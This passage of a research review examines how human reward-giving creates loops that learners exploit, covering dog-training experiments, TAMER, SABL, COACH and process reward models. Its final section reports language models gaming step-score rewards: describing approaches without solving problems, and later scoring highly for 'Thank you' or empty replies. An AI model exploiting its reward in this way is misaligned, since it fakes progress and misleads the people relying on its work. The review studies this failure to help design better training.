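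She then had only five buttons with which to correct him, and none gave the mild praise of 0.3 that would have kept Fido informed without making his loop worthwhile at γ = 0.9. She could give nothing instead of praise, but that may feel like withdrawing approval from a dog that has just done the right thing. Or she could keep praising him and use a shock for the garden. That would also have stopped the loop at that discount factor, but some people may not have wanted to do it. The coarse buttons also helped the researchers, because anyone who changed course had to do so in large steps.

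Participants also had little time to adjust. Someone who worked out at the end of day seven what her dog was doing had at most 30 moves left to test a new approach. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people teach by default and how slowly most of them change their methods, but much weaker evidence about owners or parents who have months to notice a problem. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create reward cycles that real children learn to exploit.

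## Other tasks, instructions and displays

Every reward-maximizing learner in Experiment 3 looked ahead to future rewards. A 2020 study by Chuang and colleagues included myopic reward-maximizing learners, which don't look ahead. Two of the researchers, Ho and Austerweil, had worked on the original experiments. The study used a task in which a teacher who rewards only correct steps usually fails.

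### A dog that starts beside the door

The yard is now a corridor of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog starts on the tile next to the door and can move only left or right. If it goes through the door, the program puts it back on the starting tile. Getting the dog through the door once is therefore easy, but the teacher has to get it to prefer going right from all four tiles.

The dog learns about a tile only by moving from it, so it has to visit all four. A dog that has learned to go right from the first tile will keep going home and will see the rest of the corridor only by accident. The teacher has to lure it away from the door by rewarding steps to the left or punishing steps to the right, and later reverse those lessons. Chuang and colleagues compare this to teaching a child to forage for berries when she is already standing at a good bush.

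Each participant trained three dogs, with at most 40 moves per dog. They gave feedback on a slider from −1 to +1 or pressed a button to do nothing. On one move in ten, a squirrel appeared on a randomly chosen side and the dog chased it. A "brain scanner" above the corridor showed how much the dog liked each direction on each tile and which way it planned to go. Teachers in the nine-tile yard could see only the dog's behavior.

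The researchers recruited 791 people and analyzed data from 749. Most of the dogs were *Q-learners*, which are model-free learners that update the value of a move like this:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (feedback + γ × best value on the next tile)

The *learning rate*, α, sets how much weight the latest experience gets. It was 0.9 for all the Q-learners, which differed only in their discount factor, γ. The other dogs were action-signaling learners, which kept either a running sum or a running average of the feedback on each move. For about half the participants, the scanner also showed a live preview of the dog's preferences as they dragged the slider.

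| Learner | Dogs trained successfully, no live preview | Dogs trained successfully, live preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 47% | 51% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 35% | 37% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 25% | 22% |
| Action-signaling, running sum | 33% | 30% |
| Action-signaling, running average | 26% | 27% |

People did best with the myopic dog and worst with the most patient one. This is the study's cleanest comparison because the Q-learners differed only in γ.

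A dog's patience can confuse its teacher. Suppose a dog at the far end of the corridor steps right and gets a reward of +1, so it gives that step a value of 0.9. It then steps back to the left, and the teacher punishes it with −0.5. If γ = 0, the step left gets a value of −0.45, as the teacher would expect. If the dog is patient, with γ = 0.9, the step gets 0.9 × (−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) = +0.28, because it leads back to a tile where the dog expects another reward. The scanner then shows that the dog likes going left, even though the teacher has just punished it for doing so.

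The corridor results for action-signaling dogs are harder to reconcile with Experiment 3, where people taught these dogs more successfully than reward-maximizing ones. This time, people did clearly worse with action-signaling dogs than with myopic Q-learners, and not much better than with patient ones. If people give feedback as a message, a learner that interprets it that way should have been among the easiest to teach.

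### An action-signaling learner that ignores the future

The two kinds of learner are closely related. Chuang and colleagues' action-signaling dog stores the probability that each move is the right one. When it gets feedback f on a move, it multiplies that move's probability by e^(κf), where κ is a positive constant, and then rescales the probabilities on that tile to add up to 1.

Rescaling divides every probability on the tile by the same number, so it doesn't change which move comes out on top. Without it, the logarithm of the score simply goes up by κf each time:

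log(new score) = log(old score) + κf

Since κ multiplies all feedback equally, it doesn't affect the order either. A dog that starts with no preference will choose the move with the largest running sum of feedback. The formula has no term for the next tile, so the dog ignores the future.

This also describes the Bayesian learner that Ho and colleagues used, if it starts with all policies equally likely. In that model, the ratio of the likelihood for a right move to the likelihood for a wrong one is e^(βf), so each piece of feedback multiplies the odds by the same kind of factor.

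Chuang and colleagues then replaced the sum with an average. After n pieces of feedback on a move, the average is

new average = (1 − 1/n) × old average + (1/n) × f

This is the Q-learning formula with γ = 0 and a learning rate of 1/n. A learner that averages messages about which moves are right can therefore do the same calculation as one that seeks only immediate reward. Researchers can't tell from how people teach such a learner which kind they think they are teaching.

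### How long the dog remembers

If the action-signaling dogs ignore the future, as the myopic Q-learner does, they should be about as easy to teach as it is. They weren't, most likely because of memory. Suppose a teacher lures the dog left with two rewards of +1 and later punishes the same step with −1.

| Feedback on the same step | Running sum | Running average | Q-learner, γ = 0, α = 0.9 | Q-learner, γ = 0, α = 0.1 |
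|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| +1 | 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.80 | 0.07 |

If the dog has had no feedback on going right from this tile, that move still has a value of 0, so both action-signaling dogs still favor going left. The Q-learner in the experiment no longer does, because its learning rate of 0.9 puts nearly all the weight on the latest feedback. The running-sum dog would need two more punishments to switch.

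Chuang and colleagues give much the same explanation in the 2021 version of the study. They write that once an action-signaling dog is confident about a move, the lesson is hard to undo, and the corridor requires the teacher to undo it.

They also state that the learning rate makes no difference to how well people can teach. They prove this for action-signaling dogs that start with no preference, and say that Q-learners behave similarly. The last two columns of the table contradict the claim about Q-learners. With a learning rate of 0.1, a myopic Q-learner given the same feedback still prefers to go left. The learner people liked best was both myopic and forgetful, so the study can't separate the effects of the two traits.

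### What happens to a teacher who only marks right and wrong

Going right is correct on every tile of the corridor. A teacher who rewards a step to the left therefore misleads a dog that treats rewards as signals about which action is correct.

Suppose a teacher never does this, and always rewards steps to the right and punishes steps to the left. The dog's first move is equally likely to be in either direction. If it goes right, the reward teaches it to keep going home, and only a squirrel can get it off the first tile. The teacher does best if the dog happens to go left from each of the first three tiles, which has a probability of one in eight. The punishments then teach it that left was wrong on all three, and a fourth move at the far end completes the training. Including dogs that squirrels later lead away from the first tile, this teacher would succeed with about a quarter of dogs in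 40 moves.

If people rewarded every step right and punished every step left, a myopic Q-learner and an action-signaling dog would have the same success rate, because a long memory and a short one would lead to the same choices. People did much better with the myopic Q-learner, so many of them must have given feedback that didn't simply mark steps as correct or incorrect. Most likely they lured the dog left and then corrected it, which would mean that people can use rewards to move a learner around when the task clearly requires it. The nine-tile yard didn't require it, since the correct steps led the dog past every tile on the path.

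Chuang and colleagues excluded 203 of the 2,247 dogs because they had learned in fewer than 11 moves, the average for an optimal teacher. The researchers regarded these successes as luck, and gave the example of a person who punishes every step while the dog happens to walk all the way left. But that person has also correctly marked four steps as wrong, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Because 11 is an average, even an optimal teacher must sometimes finish sooner.

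The 2021 version shows how much the exclusion matters. It reports 915 dogs trained by 305 people, with success rates of 56% at γ = 0, 28% at γ = 0.9 and 35% for action-signaling dogs. The 305 people appear to be five of the live-preview groups from 2020, with the quick successes restored. The sizes of those groups add up to 305, and the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of dogs in groups of those sizes. The 2021 version is therefore probably a reanalysis and not a replication, but it shows that the ranking stays the same when the quick successes are included.

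The paper also reports that people did significantly better with the myopic Q-learner than with the action-signaling dog (p = 0.010) or the most patient Q-learner (p < 0.001). The difference between the action-signaling dog and the most patient Q-learner was not significant.

### Equally easy for a perfect teacher

Chuang and colleagues also proved that a perfect teacher could train all these learners equally fast if they start with the same preferences. A dog's choice depends only on which move it ranks highest on a tile. For every learner, the right amount of feedback can put its latest move anywhere in that ranking. A teacher who knows how to train one dog can therefore train another by replacing each reward with one that has the same effect on the second dog's ranking. If both dogs encounter the same squirrels, they make the same moves and finish at the same time.

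The researchers estimated the 11-move average by training a program to teach. The program used the smallest rewards and punishments that would get the dog to the far end, and then taught the dog to go right from each tile. In the 2020 analysis, people who succeeded took 21 to 25 moves on average.

Small rewards help because they are easy to undo. A teacher who has lured a running-sum dog with +0.1 can cancel the lesson with −0.1, or reverse it with a slightly more negative reward. After several rewards of +1, though, the teacher can't do this in one step, because the slider stops at −1. The proof allows rewards of any size.

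Two learners can be equally quick to train for a teacher who never makes a mistake, yet differ in how well they recover from a teacher's mistakes. For example, a forgetful dog is easier to train for anyone who gives large rewards and later regrets them, whatever that person believes about how dogs learn. The proof therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Chuang and colleagues drew from it in 2021, that any difference in people's success must come from their assumptions about how the learner works.

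### Showing teachers what the learner is thinking

In the corridor, showing teachers a live preview of how the learner's values changed, which might help them create fewer unwanted incentives, did not raise the success rate (p = 0.42). With the preview, successful training was slightly shorter for five of the six learners, falling from about 25 moves to 22 for the most patient Q-learner.

This tests the preview but not the scanner. Every participant saw the dog's updated values after each piece of feedback, and no comparison group saw only its behavior, so the study can't show how much the scanner helped. The instructions also explained that the dog does what it prefers most on each tile, which may have encouraged people to think about one step at a time. Still, teachers of the most patient Q-learner could see its preferences become wrong, and they failed with about three dogs in four.

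People may not naturally think about how rewards change a learner's values. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, asked nine people to watch a program learn to cross a grid of ice and holes and to imagine that they were teaching it, although they could not intervene. Of the 264 statements they made, 50 were about how the program made decisions, and only 18 were about how it updated what it had learned. Some participants also credited it with goals that its rewards did not encode, such as reaching the exit safely.

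One interview question was about what was going on in the program's "brain", which may have prompted people to describe it as a thinking being. In a second study, Hilpert and colleagues used less humanlike robots and changed the questions. The same four themes appeared in the answers of 34 people: the robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and learning. Nobody gave rewards in either study, so neither shows how these beliefs affect teaching.

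A simpler display did change how people taught. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, had people teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. In one version, before acting, Sophie looked at the objects it might use next. Teachers who saw these glances gave less guidance than those who didn't when Sophie had few actions to choose from, and more when it had many. They could tell from the glances when their help was useful, without having to understand any numbers.

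### A separate way to say what to do next

Sophie's teachers also used rewards for a purpose that neither of Ho and colleagues' hypotheses covers. Thomaz and Breazeal found in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) that people gave rewards to suggest what the learner should do next, as well as to judge what it had just done. Players could attach a reward to a particular object, and Thomaz reports that 15 of 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf. Sophie had not done anything with it yet, so Thomaz interpreted the reward as a suggestion to pick it up.

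A learner that treats all feedback as a judgment of its last action will misinterpret such a reward. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore let people right-click an object to tell Sophie to pay attention to it. People still gave rewards and punishments by dragging the mouse up or down. Sophie learned significantly better on several measures. However, part of the improvement may have come from the change to the learner, because Sophie now used the teacher's hints to choose what to try.

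The two researchers later added a button just for encouragement, and people then used the ordinary feedback less to encourage the learner.

The teachers in Ho and colleagues' experiments had only one slider or one row of buttons, so they could tell the dog to keep going only by rewarding the step it had just taken. Some of the generous praise for intermediate actions may have been encouragement or advice about the next step. Adding a separate "keep going" button in the nine-tile yard would test this. If rewards for ordinary steps fell and the loops disappeared, the loops would have arisen partly because teachers had no other way to communicate.

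Sophie's teachers gave more positive than negative feedback overall, according to *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, whereas rewards and punishments from the dogs' teachers in Experiment 1a were almost balanced. Sophie's teachers also gave rewards more often as training went on, at least for the first three quarters of a session. This is consistent with the shrinking rewards in Experiments 2a and 2b, since people can give smaller rewards more often, but it means that people don't always give less feedback over time.

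### Teaching people a different way to judge

Another approach is to change the instructions. In the closest study, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two short routes through a delivery game was better, rather than having them reward single steps. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains programs on such judgments. It requires an assumption about what people are judging, and the researchers focused on two possibilities.

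Under the first, *partial return*, people add up the points earned along each route and prefer the larger total. Under the second, *regret*, they prefer the route with the better decisions. The regret of a single step is

regret = V(s) − Q(s, a)

V(s) is the most the vehicle could still earn from where it is, and Q(s, a) is the most it could still earn if it takes action a next. The regret of a step is V(s) − Q(s, a), so a perfect step has zero regret. This is the advantage function with the sign reversed, for a learner that otherwise plays perfectly. A route that picks up a few coins but drives away from the goal can have both a higher partial return and higher regret than a route that heads straight for the goal but hasn't reached it yet.

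The two models resemble the two hypotheses about teachers. The partial return model adds up rewards, while the regret model measures how far each action falls short of the right one.

All participants first learned the game's rules and point values. The researchers then tried three ways of moving people toward one of the two models.

| Change | People in each group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
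|---|---|---|---|
| Show each route's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

In the last row, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" One alternative asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the other asked which reflected better decision-making.

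People can therefore learn to judge by total points, and even a few words in the question can shift their judgments in that direction. But untrained people's judgments in the second game were already closer to regret. They fitted the regret model better than the judgments of people trained in partial return fitted the partial-return model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that this left regret training little room to improve the fit, and that learning to calculate regret also tired people out.

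The p-values probably make the results from the small groups look more reliable than they are. The tests count each judgment as a data point, and each person made about 50 judgments, so ten people supply up to 500 data points. One person with unusual habits could affect many of these.

The study also shows only that people can adopt a different rule for judging. Comparing two finished routes is easier than choosing rewards for a learner that will react to them.

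Just knowing that a machine will learn from them can change how people act. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, asked people to accept or reject proposed splits of small sums of money. (This Ho is Chien-Ju Ho, not the Mark Ho who ran the dog experiments.) WashU Arts & Sciences reports that participants who believed their choices would train an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them the training had stopped. The choices were examples for the AI to follow, not rewards, but they show that people will adjust their behavior to teach a learner even when they are told nothing about how it works.

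### What the dog experiments have not varied

Neither Ho and colleagues nor Chuang and colleagues told teachers outright that the learner would plan ahead to get as much total reward as possible. Adding a sentence that says this would separate two explanations of the loops. If teachers who read it stopped creating loops, they must normally assume a different kind of learner. If they understood it and still created loops, their difficulty would be with designing incentives, which is hard even for engineers. An example of a dog pacing back and forth to earn more biscuits could help people who find the sentence too abstract.

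The researchers also haven't tested the most informative combinations of task and learner: a myopic reward-maximizing dog in the nine-tile yard, and an action-signaling dog in the corridor that forgets as quickly as the Q-learners. Without these tests, a difference in how well people teach two dogs may reflect the dogs' patience in the yard and their memory in the corridor.

The teachers gave up nothing when they handed out biscuits and praise, whereas a real owner has limited biscuits and patience. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher's own interests can affect the feedback. If each biscuit reduced the participant's bonus, people might reward fewer intermediate steps and so remove the loops without thinking about how the learner works.

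The learners were also cartoons that couldn't ask what a reward meant, unlike a real child or a program based on a language model. Teachers who can answer in words have less need to teach everything through rewards, so these results may not apply to them.

All the evidence on the nine-tile yard comes from one group of researchers. Ho and colleagues repeated their findings with new feedback scales and with a child as the learner, but the corridor study used a different task and shared two of the original researchers. A new team could repeat Experiment 3 with more than 30 people per learner and publish each teacher's feedback alongside the dog's moves. This would also settle how many teachers changed their approach, which Ho's thesis and the 2019 article report differently.

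## What happens when people train machine learners

Engineers were letting people train programs with rewards and punishments long before the dog experiments. They wanted the programs to learn the task and weren't trying to support a hypothesis about teachers. Most of their studies come from other laboratories and use other tasks, so they help show whether reward cycles appear outside the nine-tile yard.

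### A chat program with 254 teachers

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes Cobot, a program in LambdaMOO, an online community where people chatted by typing. Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two people or staying silent. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it, and it also counted a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment. It learned separate preferences for each person and combined those of whoever was in the room.

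Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people. At most about one action in twenty drew a response. Most people soon lost interest, and 218 of the 254 responded 20 times or fewer, but one person responded 594 times. This person liked "roll calls", a word game in which people join in if they agree with a statement, and Cobot learned to start one 99% of the time for this person.

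Cobot's average reward fell, even from the person whose taste it had learned well. The reasons Isbell and colleagues give are that people's tastes change as a novelty wears off and that satisfied people stop responding. If a program's progress were measured by the reward it received, it would have appeared to be getting worse.

The decline resembles the shrinking rewards in Experiments 2a and 2b, and boredom could explain it equally well. We also can't use Cobot to learn whether people's rewards keep a learner from finishing, because a conversation has no goal.

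### Positive circuits

A decade later, Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), noticed a pattern in the programs that people had trained since Cobot. Programmers who write the rewards themselves rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, but for programs with human teachers, engineers had mostly chosen values between 0.7 and 0.9, and sometimes zero. One program used 0.99, but it acted every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% as much as an immediate one. Nobody had pointed out or explained this trend toward short-sighted learners.

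Knox and Stone's explanation begins with teachers' tendency to reward more than they punish. They looked back at 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs could not clear ten lines a game, but their teachers still gave them more reward than punishment.

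With so much reward available, some route that leads back to its starting point will probably earn more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone called such a route a *positive circuit*. It is the same thing as the positive reward cycle in the dog experiments, which Ho and colleagues published three years later. With a discount factor of γ = 1, repeating the circuit forever is worth an infinite amount, which is more than any reward for finishing. With γ = 0.99, a circuit that earns an average of 0.5 per move is worth about 50.

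The researchers first tested the idea on the hill-climbing car. Nineteen people had already trained the car successfully with a discount factor (γ) of 0. For each person, the researchers used a fixed model of the rewards that person gave to train new programs with 15 different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The programs that failed generally collected more predicted reward than those that reached the top. The researchers watched five of the cars trained at γ = 1, and all five went round in circuits.

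At γ = 1 the cars often drove well at first and then got worse. They had 4,000 attempts to learn that circling brought more reward. The dogs in Experiment 3 had only ten days, so some that seemed well trained might have started circling if the experiment had gone on longer.

These teachers had been rewarding a myopic learner, however, and might have taught a far-sighted one differently, so Knox and Stone ran a second experiment. In it, 42 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a robot frog to find water as fast as possible in a maze of 30 tiles. The shortest route took 19 moves. People pressed one key to reward the robot and another to punish it, and could press repeatedly for emphasis. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

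The robot had a complete map. It estimated how much reward its teacher would give for each move, and updated its plan about 40 times per move. Its plans were close to the best possible for those estimates, so poor planning can't explain its failures. The researchers randomly assigned people to robots with different discount factors, and the more far-sighted robots did worse.

### Tasks that end and tasks that continue

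Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, repeated the experiment with one change. When the robot reached the water, its program treated the return to the start as an ordinary move, so it could take into account the rewards expected on the next trip. The teachers saw the same task as before.

| Discount factor | Robots that reached the water five times, task ends at the water | Same measure, task continues |
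|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 7 of 8 | – |
| 0.9 | 5 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| 0.99 | – | 19 of 23 |
| 1 | 1 of 7 | 12 of 23 |

The counts for the task that ends are the ones that fit the reported group sizes and test results. Dashes mark groups whose results the researchers published only in a bar chart. In the continuing task, success was similar at every discount factor below 1.

The change helps because finishing the task no longer ends the rewards. Fido, for example, would have gone home if he had expected another round. Suppose a teacher adds the same amount to the reward for every move. In a task that ends, this favors longer routes, because the robot collects the extra amount more times before it stops. In a continuing task, the robot keeps moving forever whichever route it takes, so every plan gains equally and the best one stays the best.

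After the original experiment, 35 of the 42 people's rewards contained at least one positive circuit. This is close to the share in Experiment 1a, where 36 of 39 people produced a cycle, although the two studies counted cycles differently. Knox and Stone's result independently suggests that people readily create such cycles, even when they can see the robot respond. The seven people who avoided positive circuits did so by punishing heavily, each giving at least one and a half times as much punishment as reward.

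Teachers of far-sighted robots gave less reward relative to punishment, and at γ = 0.99 and above most gave more punishment than reward. One teacher in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked. The shift toward punishment may reflect the adaptation that Ho and colleagues did not find in Experiment 3, or it may only reflect the robot's mistakes. A robot that wanders makes more wrong moves, so a teacher who just marks moves right or wrong will punish it more without understanding why it wanders. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking rewards for correct steps only.

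In the continuing task, far-sighted learning helped robots get round an obstacle. The researchers took robots that had already learned the route and blocked it two tiles before the water. Of the 19 successful robots with γ = 0.99, nine found a way round within 100 moves, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Knox and Stone suggest that the robots that got round had learned about the goal as well as the route. But a robot might also have gone round just to get back to the well-rewarded moves on the other side, so the test doesn't show that people were rewarding the goal in particular.

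Making the task continuous was not enough when the robot planned less thoroughly. In another experiment, Knox and Stone used a planner that mostly considered places near the robot's current position, as programs must in large tasks. With γ = 0.99, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 moves to 250. The robot started with a value of zero for every place. Because its teacher was generous, places it had visited soon looked better than unvisited ones, and it stayed near them.

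This weaker planner did better than the thorough one in a version of the maze that added a pit to avoid and ended the task when the learner reached the water or the pit. Knox and Stone suspect that a weak planner is less likely to find the loops that would keep it from the goal. Ho and colleagues saw a similar result in Experiment 3a, where people had more trouble teaching the learners that were better at maximizing reward.

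### A learner that looks no further than the next reward

In 2009, Knox and Stone had already built a learner that avoids circuits of this kind. TAMER works in three steps:

1. It spreads each reward over the last few moves, because people take a moment to react. In the maze, it credited moves made between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds before the key press.
2. It fits a model that predicts how much reward the teacher would give for each action in each state.
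3. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores everything that might follow.

TAMER is designed on the assumption that teachers consider long-term consequences and give more immediate reward to moves that are better in the long run. At the door, Fido would therefore take the biscuit, no matter how much praise he could collect by turning away.

The teacher has to do more work in return. TAMER can't use the goal's location to work out a route, so she must teach it the right move for every situation.

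A myopic learner can still go in circles. Looking only one step ahead protects it when a teacher rewards correct steps too generously, but not when the teacher gives the highest reward to a wrong step. For example, a state trainer, who rewards any step onto the path, might praise a step back slightly more than a step forward. If the best-rewarded moves on two neighboring tiles point toward each other, TAMER will move back and forth between them until the teacher's feedback changes.

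Bahrpeyma describes a later version, Deep TAMER, which uses a deep neural network to learn from screen images after short sessions with a teacher. Deep TAMER has the same myopic objective, so we can't tell from success with either version whether people expect a myopic learner or one that treats rewards as signals about its actions.

### Reading meaning into silence

Another way to avoid circuits is to treat feedback as information about the policy rather than as a quantity. Bahrpeyma credits Griffith and colleagues with arguing for this in 2013. On their view, a reward labels an action as right. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, added that the meaning of no feedback depends on the teacher. Silence suggests a mistake if the teacher usually praises correct actions and ignores wrong ones, but it suggests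 approval if she only scolds.

They sorted teachers by whether they responded more than half the time to correct actions and to wrong ones:

| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to a wrong action | Number of teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

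Loftin and colleagues label these numbers as participants, but the numbers add up to 227 and only 169 people took part in the two user studies they describe, so the table probably counts training sessions. Either way, more than half of the cases were reward-focused. In Experiment 1a, people left the slider near "doing nothing" for only about a tenth of moves. The dog in that experiment waited for a response to each move, whereas Loftin's teachers had about two seconds before the next event, which may have encouraged them to let mistakes pass without a response.

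The learning program, SABL, describes a teacher with three numbers. The first, ε, is the chance that she misjudges an action. The other two, μ⁺ and μ⁻, are the chances that she stays silent after an action she considers right or wrong. The probability of silence is then

- after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- after a wrong action: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

A reward-focused teacher with ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9 stays silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones, so silence is evidence, by a factor of about six, that the action was wrong. A reward is evidence, by a factor of 19, that it was correct. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence isn't evidence either way, as in Ho and colleagues' model.

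SABL requires the teacher's strategy as an input, but an extended version, I-SABL, infers it. Once clear feedback has shown which action is right in some situations, I-SABL can check how often the teacher stayed silent after right and wrong actions there. It then uses that pattern to interpret the teacher's silence in other situations.

Loftin and colleagues tested both programs by asking people to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. The rats came from 12 points around the edge, and the dog had to run toward each rat. They compared the programs with two others that treated feedback as numbers. One ignored silence, as TAMER-like learners do, and the other counted it as a reward of zero, as Cobot did.

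| Study | Learner | Sessions in which it learned every correct response |
|---|---|---|
| First (126 people) | SABL | 53% |
| First | Numerical, ignores silence | 17% |
| First | Numerical, counts silence as zero | 19% |
| Second (43 people) | I-SABL | 50% |
| Second | SABL | 23% |

SABL's success rate fell from 53% to 23% between the studies, so only comparisons within a study are reliable. Many people also gave up, and only 71 of the 126 in the first study finished training at least one dog. The programs differed in more than how they treated silence, since SABL used only the last key press after each action, while the numerical learners added up all of them.

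The rat task also can't produce a positive circuit, because the dog's choice has no effect on where the next rat appears. The results therefore show that treating feedback as evidence can speed up learning, but not that it prevents looping. To test route learning, Loftin and colleagues used simulated teachers in a grid of 225 tiles. I-SABL identified a reward-focused teacher's target after an average of 69 moves, compared with 153 for a version of SABL that wrongly assumed a balanced teacher. A version that assumed a punishment-focused teacher usually failed, because it treated the teacher's silence as approval. The simulated teachers followed the model that the learners used to interpret their feedback, but real teachers may not.

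In that grid, the learner was limited to 192 target policies, each of which led efficiently to some goal, so it could never infer that its teacher wanted it to pace back and forth. It would have to treat a state trainer's praise for a backward step as a mistake or as a hint about a different goal. This is a useful safeguard if the designer knows what kinds of tasks people will teach, but otherwise it seriously limits what the learner can be taught.

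SABL also ignores the size of a reward and assumes that the teacher's strategy stays the same, but Cobot's teachers stopped responding once they were satisfied. If the reward-focused teacher above rewards a correct action ten times and then stops because the dog has learned it, a learner that still assumes her old strategy will treat every silence as evidence of a mistake, and after 17 silences it will rate the action as more likely wrong than right. I-SABL can update its estimate of her strategy, but it cannot represent a teacher whose strategy changes over time.

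### Feedback as a comparison

COACH, the program that MacGlashan and colleagues built in 2017, is designed for teachers whose feedback changes as the learner improves. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, or how much better an action was than the learner's usual behavior. After each action it adjusts its policy directly:

change in policy settings = α × f × (direction that makes the action more likely)

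Here f is the feedback and α sets the size of the adjustment. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A satisfied teacher can therefore stop responding without undoing what the learner has learned. COACH can also learn from a teacher who rewards a detour when the learner is doing poorly and scolds the same detour when it is doing well, because it doesn't treat feedback as a fixed rating of the action.

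In this simple form, COACH doesn't add up the feedback it expects from later moves, so the prospect of more praise doesn't lead it to turn away from the house. But it depends on teachers to punish actions that are worse than usual. Suppose a dog on the path is equally likely to step forward or back. If it steps back and a state trainer praises it (+0.5), then with α = 1 and a standard way of turning settings into probabilities, the chance of stepping back rises from 50% to 62%. That makes the dog more likely to step back and be praised again. If the trainer gives more praise for stepping forward, that move will become more likely on average, but a short run of bad luck can establish the wrong habit. A teacher who followed the advantage function would have scolded the dog for stepping back.

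COACH also learns little from a teacher who uses rewards purely as incentives. If Fido's owner gives him no feedback except a biscuit at the door, the simple rule improves only his last move, because the feedback for the others was zero. To learn more from the biscuit, the program has to also credit his earlier moves.

Some of the mismatches between people's feedback and the advantage function would not harm COACH's learning. Punishing a dog that always takes the detour would push it toward the better route, and praising a dog that is already perfect would only strengthen its correct behavior.

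Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review lists no formal guarantee for TAMER or Deep TAMER. For COACH, it reports a proof of convergence that depends on interpreting feedback as advantage. The review also suggests the same idea applies to other training signals that depend on the learner's current skill, including some that programs generate for themselves. Whether treating those signals as ordinary rewards makes training unstable is an open question.

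### Adding up step scores for language models

Engineers now also train language models on step-by-step scores. A *process reward model* scores each step of a written solution to a problem. Developers can use the scores to choose the best of several finished solutions, or as rewards to train the model that writes them. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that training on these rewards can fail badly if the model is trained to maximize their sum.

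They trained their scorer on a public collection of solutions in which people had marked each step as correct or not. They then used the scorer to train language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Training to maximize the sum of the scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems and rewarding the correct ones did not prevent the collapse.

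Some kinds of steps scored higher than others. In one example, a solution began with three steps that laid out an approach, followed by six that carried it out and contained errors. The scorer gave the opening steps high scores and the errors low ones. Summing the scores made the opening steps more likely and the faulty steps less likely, so the model learned to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it.

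Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to value a solution by its lowest-scoring step. They put this into practice by reweighting the scores:

new score = r × e^(−r/T) / (sum of e^(−r/T) over all steps)

Here r is a step's original score and T is a small positive number, which the researchers set to 0.1. Nearly all the weight falls on the worst step, so adding good steps can't make up for a bad one. With this change, the model's average rose to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when it was rewarded only for correct final answers. Combining the new scores with checked answers on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%.

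The same rule would keep Fido out of the flowerbeds, because the lowest feedback on his way home is praise (+0.5), while both garden loops include a scolding (−0.5). The rule wouldn't help him with a state trainer, because the lowest feedback would be +0.5 both for pacing on the path and for going home.

The minimum also doesn't reward a learner for finishing, because an answer without difficult steps has no bad steps to lower its score. When Cheng and colleagues used only the scorer's rewards, the model began to exploit them again after about 270 updates. It got high scores for replies such as "Thank you" and even for empty replies. The researchers attribute this to the scorer's design, which rates each step from what comes before it, regardless of whether a solution follows. Checking some final answers helped because it added a reward that the model could get only by solving the problem.

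As in the dog experiments, a learner that adds up scores for correct steps can avoid finishing the task even when each score is accurate as a label. The people who supplied the original labels were asked to judge correctness, so the meaning of those labels is clear, but the study does not show what people mean by a reward when they choose how to teach.

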